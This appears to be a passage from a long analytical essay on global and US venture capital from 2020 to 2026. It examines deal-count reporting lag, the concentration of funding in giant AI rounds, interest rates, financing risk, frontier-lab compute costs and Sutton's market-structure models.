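Across its row, the count for the first quarter of 2026 grew by about 30 percent in six months. No column shows a clear decline from top to bottom. The 23 percent fall comes from comparing a new count of about 6,900 with a count of about 9,000 for a quarter that was a year old. The count for that older quarter was only 8,127 in March.

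This test is rough because it covers barely a year, and quarters differ for reasons unrelated to the state of the market. Aaron Hagar, writing for the American nonprofit SSTI, traced the first-quarter jumps in US deals to accelerators, which invest in groups of startups on a fixed schedule. CB Insights may also have widened its coverage, as Quid did. Still, the evidence for a sharp fall in 2026 is weak, as is the evidence for the 21.4 percent fall in AI deals that Kommersant reported for the first nine months.

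Lag can't plausibly explain the earlier decline, from 2022 to 2024. The count for 2024 was 30 percent below the count for 2022, and it was already more than a year old when CB Insights published the figures above. Worldwide and across all sectors, venture investors did make far fewer investments after the boom ended.

For 2025, the databases disagree even on whether the number of venture deals worldwide rose or fell. PitchBook's data showed a rise, as reported in GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*, while CB Insights' data showed a fall.

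### Where the deals disappeared

The US count rose while the world count fell partly because deals shifted toward the US. In CB Insights' data, the US share of deals rose from 35 percent in the first quarter of 2022 to 43 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Asia's share fell from 31 to 28 percent over the same period, and Europe's from 24 to 23 percent. Late reporting distorts shares less than counts, as long as late reports are about equally common in every region.

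In Asia, the number of deals fell more than 10 percent in 2025 to 11,389, and the money invested fell to $76.3 billion, the lowest since 2020, according to PitchBook figures reprinted by GamesBeat. Only about 20 percent of Asian deals involved AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States. GamesBeat also reported that more US deals were completed in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in any quarter since early 2022. Asia has had fewer AI companies to offset the decline in other sectors.

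Funding and deal counts have diverged more visibly in Europe. Startups there raised $31.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the most since mid-2022, across about 1,400 deals, Kommersant reported from CB Insights data. Crunchbase's data also show the best quarter in four years (Dina, 2026, *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years*). Five companies took 36 percent of the European money, led by the AI developer Mistral with $3.5 billion. The five included Liverpool Football Club, which shows how broadly a database can define a startup. Kommersant also reported a 21 percent fall in the number of European deals, but this again compares a first count with an older one.

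Very large AI rounds happen mostly in the United States, which has a larger share of the world's private AI investment than of its newly funded AI companies. In Stanford HAI's data, it had 83 percent of the investment and 56 percent of the companies in 2025. Private AI investment grew by 160 percent in the United States, 32 percent in China and 7 percent in Europe.

### How much the largest rounds take

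Kyle Stanford's PitchBook analyst note, *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025), reports that the US top-ten share rose from 18.8 percent in 2024 to 38.9 percent in the first nine months of 2025, easily the highest in the series. Four rounds made up $77.5 billion of the $250 billion.

The number of very valuable companies raising money doesn't explain this. In 2021, 81 US deals valued the company at $5 billion or more, and they raised $46.4 billion in total. In the first nine months of 2025, NVCA counted 69 such deals, which raised $109.6 billion. The mean deal size almost tripled, from about $570 million to $1.6 billion.

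In the first quarter of 2026, the top five companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks, raised $195.6 billion, or 73.2 percent of the $267.2 billion that US startups raised. OpenAI's round alone was $122 billion. The mega-round share rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2025 and 87.5 percent in the first half of 2026. AI's share of US venture money rose from 54 percent to 65.5 percent and then 86 percent over the same periods.

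AI's share of deals barely changed, from 43.3 percent in 2025 to 43.2 percent in the first half of 2026. CB Insights' worldwide figures look similar, with AI at about 36 percent of deals in the first nine months of 2025 and 35 percent a year later. So almost none of the 2026 jump in AI's share of the money came from AI companies making up a larger share of those funded.

At least in 2025, the concentration of money in AI came from later rounds, and from a handful of companies within them. Kyle Stanford found that AI companies closed 46.5 percent of early-stage deals in the first nine months of the year but received 41.4 percent of the money, so their early rounds were somewhat smaller on average than those of other companies.

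Concentration has eased since the peak. AI's share of US venture money fell from 86 percent for the first half of 2026 to 82.7 percent for the first nine months, which implies roughly 70 percent for the third quarter alone. Worldwide, OpenAI raised 43 percent of all venture money in the first quarter, while the four largest AI rounds in the third quarter took about 13 percent. Those rounds were $10 billion for OpenAI, $5 billion each for Databricks and the AI lab Safe Superintelligence, and $3.9 billion for the data center company Crusoe.

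The worldwide share of mega-rounds fell much less, from 86 percent in the first quarter to 81 in the second and 80 in the third. The number of mega-rounds rose from 250 in the first quarter to 299 in the third, while their mean size halved, from about $980 million to $500 million. Funding was spread more evenly among the large rounds, but that does not mean small rounds recovered.

Funding was still more concentrated in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In CB Insights' data, the mega-round share was 14 points higher than the 66 percent recorded in the third quarter of 2025. Observers already thought the market unusually concentrated in 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) reported from Crunchbase's data that 18 companies had taken a third of the world's venture money.

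### What remains without the giant rounds

Removing the five largest rounds from the first quarter of 2026 leaves:

$267.2 billion − $195.6 billion = $71.6 billion

This amount alone doesn't show whether the market is healthy or short of funding. The nearest comparison is with the first nine months of 2025, when investment excluding the ten largest rounds was about $153 billion, or $51 billion a quarter. The comparison isn't exact, because it excludes fewer than five rounds per quarter for 2025. Excluding five from each quarter would lower the 2025 figure, so the remainder grew by at least 40 percent.

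The second quarter of 2026 was weaker. US startups raised about $145.5 billion, including $87.2 billion in seven rounds of $1 billion or more. The other rounds totaled $58.3 billion. Removing only the five largest rounds would leave slightly more, which is still above the 2025 average.

A remainder of this kind contains many rounds of several hundred million dollars, however, and a startup looking for $5 million gains little from them. A stricter test removes every mega-round. CB Insights publishes the figures by quarter, and adding the two later quarters from Foley & Lardner and Kommersant gives these worldwide averages:

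| Quarterly average | Number of mega-rounds | Money in mega-rounds | Money in smaller rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 274 | $66 billion | $63 billion |
| 2023 | 133 | $39 billion | $42 billion |
| 2024 | 143 | $47 billion | $39 billion |
| 2025 | 194 | $76 billion | $42 billion |
| 2026, nine months | 271 | $189 billion | $40 billion |

The amount raised in smaller rounds (last column) has barely changed since 2023. It stayed between $37 billion and $46 billion in every quarter from the start of 2023 to September 2026, while the money in mega-rounds nearly quintupled. The 2026 figure should rise a little as late reports arrive. Funding from smaller rounds fell sharply during 2022, from $81 billion a quarter to under $50 billion.

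The number of mega-rounds in 2026 is also about the same as in 2022. They now bring in almost three times as much money.

The United States looks much the same, with slightly more growth. Rounds under $100 million brought in about $24 billion a quarter in 2024 and $26 billion in both 2025 and the first half of 2026. Companies outside AI raised about $25 billion a quarter in 2024 and $28 billion in both later periods, less than half of the $59 billion a quarter they raised in 2021. These amounts aren't adjusted for inflation, so in real terms neither total has grown since 2025.

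Excluding the five largest rounds, the US market has grown, but excluding all mega-rounds, it has held steady since 2023 at a level far below the boom. By either measure, money for ordinary rounds has not collapsed during the rise of giant ones.

### The typical round

Median rounds have grown too, except at the very beginning. These are the US medians in PitchBook and NVCA's data, in millions of dollars:

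| Stage | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3.5 | 3.0 | −14% |
| Series A | 14.0 | 19.4 | +39% |
| Series B | 30.0 | 40.0 | +33% |
| Series C | 50.0 | 74.0 | +48% |
| Series D and later | 100.0 | 150.0 | +50% |

(The *Yearbook* medians for seed and Series A in 2025 are slightly higher.)

Giant rounds alone can't raise medians this much, so rounds have also grown at lesser-known companies. This growth began well before 2026. The median Series A was $7.5 million in 2020, and the median Series C rose from $35 million that year to $75 million in the first quarter of 2026.

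Comparing rounds within a stage also removes most of the effect of a changing mix of companies. Some remains because the meaning of the stage labels has changed. Roseanne Wincek, co-founder of the venture firm Renegade Partners, told Chittum that a Series A of $25 million to $50 million is now unremarkable, whereas earlier in Wincek's career it would have been "a large C or D". Investors also expect more progress before a Series A. Some of today's Series A companies would have counted as Series B a decade ago, so part of the rise in the median comes from relabeling.

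The median deal worldwide has grown more slowly. CB Insights puts it at $2.6 million in 2022, $2.1 million in 2023, $2.4 million in 2024 and $3.1 million in 2025. Kommersant puts it at $3.4 million for the first nine months of 2026. The mean more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, from $23 million to $49.8 million.

Even the modest rise in the median may shrink. CB Insights first put the median at $4 million for the first quarter of 2026 and $4.2 million for the second, both well above the later nine-month figure. This is probably because it added more small rounds to its database after the first counts, which raises the number of deals and lowers the median.

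## Did pandemic caution or higher interest rates cause it?

Pandemic caution probably reduced new investments for a few months in 2020, and higher interest rates help explain why ordinary venture funding shrank after 2021. Neither explains the giant AI rounds, which grew most after the pandemic, while rates were well above their 2021 level.

### Investing without meeting the founders

Investors know far more about the companies they have already funded than about new ones, and they lose money if the companies they have funded fail. When the economy becomes hard to predict, they may save their cash for follow-on rounds and turn new companies away. Lockdowns also made it harder to fund new companies in 2020, because investors couldn't visit founders.

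If this is what happened, first financings should have fallen while follow-on rounds held up. Because follow-on rounds are usually larger, the shift toward them would also have raised the mean round size.

Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Financial Distancing*, found that early-stage US deals in PitchBook's data fell 38 percent, from an average of 112.3 a week in the four months before March 4, 2020 to 69.7 a week in the two months after. Later-stage deals changed much less. In CB Insights' data, the early-stage drop was 26 percent.

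Reporting lag probably exaggerates these drops. The paper appeared in May 2020 and its data run to May 2, so the databases had only weeks to record the latest small rounds. Howell and colleagues also compared each week with the same week a year earlier, but the databases had had a year longer to record rounds from those earlier weeks.

A survey that doesn't depend on deal records confirms that the slowdown was real. For *Venture Capitalists and COVID-19*, Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,033 investors at 915 venture firms between June 29 and July 15, 2020. The investors reported investing at 71 percent of their normal pace in the first half of the year and expected to invest at 81 percent in the second.

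Investors who had slowed down most often cited difficulty evaluating deals. Before the pandemic, investors spent an average of 118 hours examining each company they backed and called ten references. Some who had slowed down also wanted to keep money for follow-on rounds, as the pandemic explanation predicts.

Other survey answers fit less well. Late-stage investors reported a larger slowdown than the rest, the opposite of what Howell and colleagues found in the deal counts, though only 97 respondents worked exclusively on the middle and late stages. Investors had also barely changed how they spent their time since a similar survey in 2016, with about one hour more a week on companies they owned and two hours less on finding new ones.

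The slowdown was also short. If investors had kept to the pace they reported and expected, 2020 would have ended about a quarter below normal. But PitchBook counts 4,008 first financings in the United States that year, slightly more than the 3,911 in 2019. A follow-up survey, reported in the version of the survey paper published a year later (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2021), found that deals recovered faster than investors had expected.

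Earlier recessions provide better evidence that caution reduces funding most for young companies, because the databases have had years to fill gaps in their records. Using monthly data on past US recessions, Howell and colleagues found that the number of early-stage deals fell by 33 percent in recessions and the money invested in them by 39 percent, with no measurable change at later stages. So this effect of caution seems real, but in 2020 it didn't last long enough to lower the annual count.

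### The decline started before the pandemic

The timing is wrong for the pandemic to have caused the decline among AI companies too. In the figures that the AI Index published in 2021, the number of newly funded companies had been falling since 2017, so the pandemic could at most have prolonged the decline. In the revised figures, the number rises in both 2020 and 2021, so there is no decline in those years to explain.

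The pandemic may have had a larger effect on where the money went. The AI Index reported that companies working on drugs and drug discovery received more than $13.8 billion in 2020, about 4.5 times as much as in 2019. That is an increase of more than $10 billion, while total private investment in AI grew by about $3.5 billion. By these figures, investment in other AI companies fell by roughly a fifth.

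Quid later revised the 2020 total upward by about a third, so the size of that fall is uncertain. Still, investment in AI companies with no connection to medicine may have fallen even though total investment grew modestly.

### Why distant profits lose value when rates rise

The interest-rate explanation starts from the fact that investors can earn interest elsewhere while they wait for a startup to pay off. To compare a future payoff with money today, they discount it:

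value today = payoff ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Here r is the yearly return investors could get elsewhere, and n is the number of years they wait. Suppose a startup will certainly pay $100 million in ten years. At 1 percent, the payoff is worth 100 ÷ 1.01¹⁰, or $90.5 million today. At 5 percent, it is worth 100 ÷ 1.05¹⁰, or $61.4 million, which is 32 percent less. If the payoff were only two years away, the same rise in rates would reduce its value by about 7 percent.

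Startups are sensitive to interest rates because most of any profits they make will come many years from now. Low rates also push investors toward risky assets, since safe bonds pay little. Hedge funds put a lot of money into venture capital during the 2021 boom. At the end of 2025, PitchBook's analysts described them as missing from the market and thought lower rates might bring them back.

Venture investors demand far more than 5 percent because so many startups fail. Gompers and colleagues found an average required return of 32 percent in 2020, compared with 31 percent in the earlier survey. At 32 percent, the $100 million payoff is worth $6.2 million today. If investors raised their requirement by the same four points, to 36 percent, it would be worth $4.6 million, or 26 percent less. It isn't clear that they do this, and the two surveys don't provide evidence either way because interest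 rates were close to zero both times.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, sets a target range for the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, and this influences most other rates. The range was 1.5 to 1.75 percent until March 3, 2020, according to the Chicago Fed, and the Federal Reserve then cut it to almost zero. It raised the range seven times in 2022 and reached 5.25 to 5.5 percent in July 2023, as the personal finance site Finder recounts. Here are the rates beside PitchBook's figures for first financings in the United States:

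| Year | Target range at end of period | First financings | Money raised | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.5–1.75% | 3,911 | $15.0 billion | $3.8 million |
| 2020 | 0–0.25% | 4,008 | $14.8 billion | $3.7 million |
| 2021 | 0–0.25% | 5,722 | $23.6 billion | $4.1 million |
| 2022 | 4.25–4.5% | 5,392 | $24.1 billion | $4.5 million |
| 2023 | 5.25–5.5% | 4,674 | $16.3 billion | $3.5 million |
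| 2024 | 4.25–4.5% | 4,679 | $17.7 billion | $3.8 million |
| 2025, nine months | 4–4.25% | 4,154 | $16.6 billion | $4.0 million |

(The means come from dividing the money by the count, so they are slightly too low if some rounds had no disclosed size.)

The boom and the slump after it fit the interest-rate explanation fairly well. First financings jumped when interest rates were low and fell 18 percent between 2021 and 2023. Worldwide, the amount invested in smaller rounds also fell sharply during 2022 and has stayed low since. Another possible cause is that exits became scarce at about the same time, though higher rates may have contributed to that scarcity too.

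Interest rates explain the pattern less well from 2024 on. In the first nine months of 2025, first financings ran about 40 percent above the 2019 pace, although rates were more than twice as high. High rates evidently don't prevent investors from backing large numbers of new companies.

Discounting also suggests that the youngest companies should suffer most, since their profits are furthest away. But investors pulled back more sharply from the largest rounds. In CB Insights' worldwide data, the number of mega-rounds halved between 2022 and 2023, while the number of all deals fell by 22 percent.

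### Giant rounds at high rates

The growth of the largest AI rounds is the biggest problem for the interest-rate explanation. The money in mega-rounds worldwide nearly quintupled between 2023 and 2026. Rates fell during that period, and the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Statement* (2025) shows a range of 3.75 to 4 percent by October 2025. But a fall from 5.25 to 3.75 percent raises the present value of a payoff ten years away by only about 15 percent.

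Smaller rounds, meanwhile, brought in about the same amount throughout. A change in interest rates affects every startup, so it can't by itself explain why investors put so much more money into one group and not the other. AI labs that spend billions now in the hope of profits much later should be among the companies that high rates hurt most.

But a higher expected payoff can outweigh higher rates. In the earlier example, an investor facing a 5 percent rate would again value the startup at $90.5 million if the expected payoff rose from $100 million to $147 million. Anyone who came to believe after 2022 that AI companies would earn twice as much as they had thought had good reason to invest more, despite the rise in rates.

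Kyle Stanford calls AI "the perfect foil to rising interest rates" for a related reason. High rates normally discourage companies from investing, but many have kept spending on AI because they expect it to replace some hiring and reduce later costs. That spending supports demand for AI startups' products.

Concentration eased in the third quarter of 2026, but that quarter's rate increase came too late to explain it. The Federal Reserve (2026) raised its target range for interest rates on September 16, for the first time in three years according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed holds interest rate steady ahead of midterm elections* (2026). Only two weeks of the quarter remained, and large rounds take longer than that to negotiate.

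### The fear that nobody will fund the next round

Howell and colleagues doubted that a shortage of money caused the drop in early 2020, because venture funds had entered the year with a record $276 billion in dry powder. They also found almost no correlation, 0.03 across 139 industries, between how far an industry's shares had fallen and how far its early-stage deals had. They suggested financing risk as an explanation. (Late reporting would also produce a drop across all industries, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.)

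Financing risk is the risk that a healthy company will fail to raise its next round because investors have become unwilling to fund companies like it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, modeled how investors respond. An investor can protect a company by giving it enough money to survive a long period without new funding. But the investor then gives up the option to stop if the early results are bad, because the founders will probably spend the money anyway.

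This example uses the values from their charts, reading the amounts as millions of dollars. A company needs $100 million per period. In each period there is a 50 percent chance that someone buys it, a 20 percent chance that it fails and a 30 percent chance that it needs another round. A buyer pays $300 million when funding is plentiful but only $100 million when it is scarce, because the company then has no good alternative. Whether funding is plentiful or scarce, there is an 80 percent chance that it stays that way in the next period. The discount rate is 10 percent.

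When funding is scarce, the expected sale price is 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100, or $140 million. The 50 percent chance of a sale is therefore worth $70 million, or about $64 million after discounting, which is far below the $100 million cost. Here is what the investment is worth after costs according to the paper's formulas, with a second column for a riskier company:

| Funding now | Money provided | 20% chance of failure | 40% chance of failure |
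|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | One period | +$23 million | +$20 million |
| Plentiful | Two periods at once | +$21 million | +$1 million |
| Scarce | One period | −$35 million | −$36 million |
| Scarce | Two periods at once | +$12 million | −$2 million |

When funding is plentiful, investors do best by backing both companies one period at a time. When it is scarce, although neither company's technology or customers have changed, the safer company is worth funding only if it gets twice as much money at once, and the riskier one isn't worth funding at all.

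The same fear can reduce the number of rounds and make the remaining ones larger, much like what was observed about AI in 2021. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf predict that in bad times less money is invested in total, fewer companies get funded, and the funded companies have more money relative to their yearly spending. Young companies suffer most because they are the most likely to fail. As anecdotal support, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf mention investors in 2009 who would fund some companies only if those companies took enough money for several years.

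The evidence supports the prediction about the number of deals better than the one about their size. Early-stage deals become much rarer in recessions, but Howell and colleagues found that the amount per deal also falls, by at least 25 percent. The mean first financing in the United States also fell, from $4.5 million in 2022 to $3.5 million in 2023. These figures don't refute the model, since companies may have cut their spending by even more.

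Chen (2025), in *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, measured the fear more directly by using language models to rate 4.1 million news articles about American startups for signs of future trouble raising money. The resulting index rose in the crashes of 2000 and 2008. Startups with higher scores were less likely to raise another round, and those that did raised smaller amounts. Some of them may simply have been weaker companies, but the result doesn't support the idea that financing risk leads to larger rounds.

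AI has not had a funding drought since 2023. Total investment is at a record, and more AI companies are getting funded. If companies were raising extra money to get through a drought, they should also be waiting longer before raising again. But PitchBook reports that the median time between rounds is three months shorter for AI companies than for others, and falling. OpenAI was raising money again two quarters after its giant round in early 2026.

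Outside AI, the time between rounds is growing and the number of US deals has fallen since 2021. Financing risk is a more plausible explanation there, although a long gap may also mean that a company tried to raise money and failed.

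## Does the cost of building AI explain the larger rounds?

Computing costs explain much of the money that frontier labs, which train the most capable general AI models, have raised since 2023. They explain less about rounds at other AI companies, and almost nothing about the jump in mega-rounds in 2021, when the most expensive training runs cost about $4 million.

### What a frontier lab pays for

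A lab makes a new model in a training run, in which thousands of chips process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months. Before that, researchers run many smaller experiments to find which methods work. Once the model is on sale, the lab needs more computing to answer users' requests (inference). It also has to pay its staff.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, broke down the expenses of three labs:

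| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research and training compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai all spent far more than they earned, and computing was the largest expense at each. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their figures when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. Anthropic's figures are less certain because they come from press reports about its projections late in the year.

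The training run that produces the finished model is a small part of the computing cost of building AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind its released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and basic research.

### The price of a training run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (plausible range 2.0 to 2.9). Epoch AI finds the same rate in its newer data. It estimates that training cost $2 million for GPT-3 (2020), $40 million for GPT-4 (2023) and $500 million for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), in 2023 dollars.

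A chart of the same data by the writer Dror Poleg shows the record cost rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. The real increase may be larger, because the data cover only some models. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have brought the record to about $740 million by then.

These are amortized costs, which count hardware only for the part of its useful life that a run uses. Suppose a lab buys a $4 billion cluster of chips that will last four years and uses all of it for a three-month training run. The run's amortized cost is a sixteenth of the price, or $250 million, plus electricity, but the lab needs the full $4 billion before it can start.

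The published cost of a training run is a poor guide to how much money a lab needs. OpenAI's $122 billion round in early 2026 would pay for more than 200 runs as expensive as Grok 4's, and no lab trains 200 such models. If cost explains a round that large, it must be the cost of all the lab's computing.

That cost is large enough to matter. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, $122 billion would last a little under two and a half years without any revenue. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling every year. If spending triples again in 2027, the money would last about a year and a half.

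### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 ahead of a planned stock-market listing, contains the most detailed public accounts of a frontier lab. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue reached $17.0 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

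Anthropic mainly blamed a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable computing under multi-year contracts.

Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, when the company took in about two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion, according to You's figures, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The share of revenue spent on compute rose from 48 percent in the second quarter to nearly 60 percent in the third.

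The filing also lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The total is 13 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but the payments are spread over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and that Anthropic expects to make most of the longer-term payments after 2030.

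The total is also not entirely firm, because conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of it, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the total.

Anthropic had hardly touched its investors' money by the time it filed. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. (The enormous net loss for that period, about $80 billion, came from revaluing notes after the company's own shares rose in value.)

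So if costs explain Anthropic's giant rounds, they are future costs. At the third-quarter pace, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than the contractual payments due over the next 12 months. Anthropic would also have to pay salaries and all other expenses. Revenue may grow enough to cover everything, but Anthropic has to sign the contracts before it knows whether it will.

Cash probably helps an AI lab sign long-term data center contracts. A supplier that builds a data center for one customer needs to believe that the customer can still pay in ten years, and a lab that suppliers doubt may have to rent at short notice at a higher price. If so, a large round would be useful even to a profitable lab.

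### When a bigger market doesn't mean more companies

High costs alone don't limit an industry to a few companies. Car factories are expensive, but a larger car market can support more of them. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton worked out when market growth brings in more companies and when it doesn't. A sunk cost is money that a company can't get back if it leaves the market, such as research spending.

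Sutton's first case has a fixed entry cost, σ. Customers spend a total of S, and N identical companies share the market, so each has revenue of S/N. More competitors also mean lower prices. In the standard model that Sutton uses, each company keeps a fraction 1/N of its revenue after paying for production. Its profit before the entry cost is therefore:

S/N × 1/N = S/N²

New companies enter as long as this profit exceeds σ. Entry stops when S/N² = σ, which gives:

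N = √(S/σ)

If the entry cost is $1 billion, there is room for four companies when customers spend $16 billion and eight when they spend $64 billion. A market four times as large holds only twice as many companies because each new one also lowers everyone's profit margins.

In the second case, customers care about quality, and companies can raise quality by spending more. Suppose each 1 percent improvement costs an extra γ percent, where γ measures how steeply costs rise. The companies are equally good at first, and each spends F. Improving quality by 1 percent then costs 1 percent of γF, while the customers it attracts raise profit by 1 percent of 2S(N − 1)²/N³. Companies keep spending until the two are equal:

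γF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³

Entry continues until the remaining companies only just recover what they spend, so F = S/N². Putting this into the previous line gives:

γ = 2(N − 1)²/N

S has canceled out, so the number of companies no longer depends on the size of the market. With γ = 4.5, for example, doubling quality costs about 23 times as much, and the equation gives four companies. Here is how the two cases compare when the minimum entry cost is $1 billion:

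| Customers spend | Companies, fixed cost | Each spends | Companies, quality race | Each spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 2 | $1 billion | 2 | $1 billion |
| $16 billion | 4 | $1 billion | 4 | $1 billion |
| $64 billion | 8 | $1 billion | 4 | $4 billion |
| $256 billion | 16 | $1 billion | 4 | $16 billion |

In the small markets, no company gains by spending more than the minimum, so the two cases are the same. As the market grows beyond $16 billion, the four companies spend more and more to compete on quality. That spending uses up all the growth, and a fifth company would lose money.

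Sutton's general claim is more modest, since real industries are messier than this example. Where spending on quality attracts customers, a market can become only so fragmented, however large it gets. Sutton tested this idea on food and drink industries in six countries. For products that companies barely advertise, such as salt and sugar, larger markets tended to be less concentrated. This pattern did not hold for heavily advertised products, where advertising played the role that research plays in the example.

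### Which parts of AI fit which case?

Frontier AI labs appear to be in a quality race. Epoch AI argues that the leading models are only slightly ahead of models that run on a personal computer, so a lab that stopped improving would struggle to keep its lead. Spending has risen along with the market, and few companies are at the top. Epoch AI names five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (the former xAI).

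The amounts don't fit the simple model, though. With four companies in its table, each spends a quarter of its revenue on quality, but Anthropic's spending on research and training compute was equal to about 91 percent of its revenue in 2025. Spending that much only makes sense for a company preparing for a much larger market. PitchBook (2026) calculates that to justify its $965 billion valuation, Anthropic needs yearly revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030 and gross margins of 40 to 50 percent.

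The cost of building AI depends partly on how much money investors will provide, so it isn't a fully independent explanation for the larger rounds. A lab that spends $50 billion chooses to do so because it expects a huge market, fears falling behind, and has investors willing to fund it. If investors became less willing, labs could train smaller models, and the cost of frontier AI would fall.

Cheap imitation is a more serious problem for the theory. A quality race limits the number of companies only if rivals can't copy the results for much less than the leaders spent. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could reproduce their results at a fraction of the cost, because most research spending goes on finding that out.

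Labs with less computing power can also invent more efficient methods, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek has done. But many experiments need a lot of computing power, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Epoch AI counts this as an advantage for richer labs. Imitation is therefore enough to keep many labs close behind the frontier, but probably not to put them in the lead.

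Most companies that build products on other companies' models fit the first case better. They can enter with a product and a few months of salaries, and the market for business software is enormous, so under the formula it has room for a very large number of companies. Some applications, such as coding tools, may turn into quality races of their own, because customers quickly notice if another tool is better.

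Data centers cost a great deal to build, but a company with twice as many customers needs roughly twice as much capacity. The capital needed for data centers therefore depends mainly on how much computing they sell.

AI also includes fields that hardly compete with one another. A better model for designing proteins doesn't win customers from a company that makes robots. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton showed that many companies can survive in a research-intensive industry if it divides into separate fields like these. Each field may have room for only a few leaders, but the total across fields can still be large.

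### Why the same technology becomes cheaper

Frontier AI is getting more expensive, but any given level of ability is quickly getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a particular benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a range of scores on five tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess.

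In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question, a roughly 725-fold drop in price.

The two trends are compatible because labs and application companies buy different things. Suppose a startup pays $1 million a year for a model that sorts customers' emails. If the price falls 13-fold within a year, the same work will then cost about $77,000 annually. The model already does the job well enough, so the startup can keep the savings.

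For the lab that sells the model, the same fall in price means last year's best product is now worth a thirteenth as much. The lab needs a better product to charge a high price again, and that takes another round of research and training, so rapidly falling prices can push it to spend more.

Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of AI ability falls by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. One explanation they suggest is that a lab can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, labs are racing for a premium that doesn't last long.

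The 13-fold figure may exaggerate the savings for real companies. Readers of the article pointed out that useful work also involves failed attempts and human checking, and that investors may be subsidizing low prices by covering the labs' losses. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was twice its compute bill, which makes a pure subsidy unlikely, but Anthropic is only one lab. A startup may also spend its savings on newer models or on agents that use far more computing per task.

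### Cheaper experiments and smaller first bets

Something similar happened to software in the 2000s. An internet startup once had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. After Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, a startup could rent a little at first and pay for more if customers came.

Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, compared the kinds of startup that benefited most from cloud computing with other startups, before and after it became available. Among the startups that benefited most, investors began to make more first investments, with less money in each. They also supervised the companies less closely and abandoned more of them after the first round, an approach the paper calls "spray and pray".

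In a hypothetical example, a startup has a 4 percent chance of becoming worth $60 million to its investors, so the bet is worth $2.4 million on average. Nobody should fund it if testing the idea costs $5 million, but at $1 million the bet is worth making, even though it will fail 24 times out of 25. At the lower cost, an investor with $50 million can make 50 such bets instead of ten.

AI coding tools should have the same effect, because they let a few people build a first product quickly. If they do, there should be more first financings, each should be smaller, and a lower share of companies should reach the next round.

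The American figures partly support this. The number of first financings has risen since 2024 while the number of Series A rounds has stayed almost flat, and the median seed round shrank in the first half of 2026. But the mean first financing grew slightly between 2024 and 2025, and the seed median could have fallen simply because the data include more rounds that are very small.

Lower building costs might reduce the number of funded companies. If two founders can reach their first paying customers with $50,000 of savings, they may never need venture capital, and a funding database won't record them. A drop in funded startups would then mean that starting a company had become easier.

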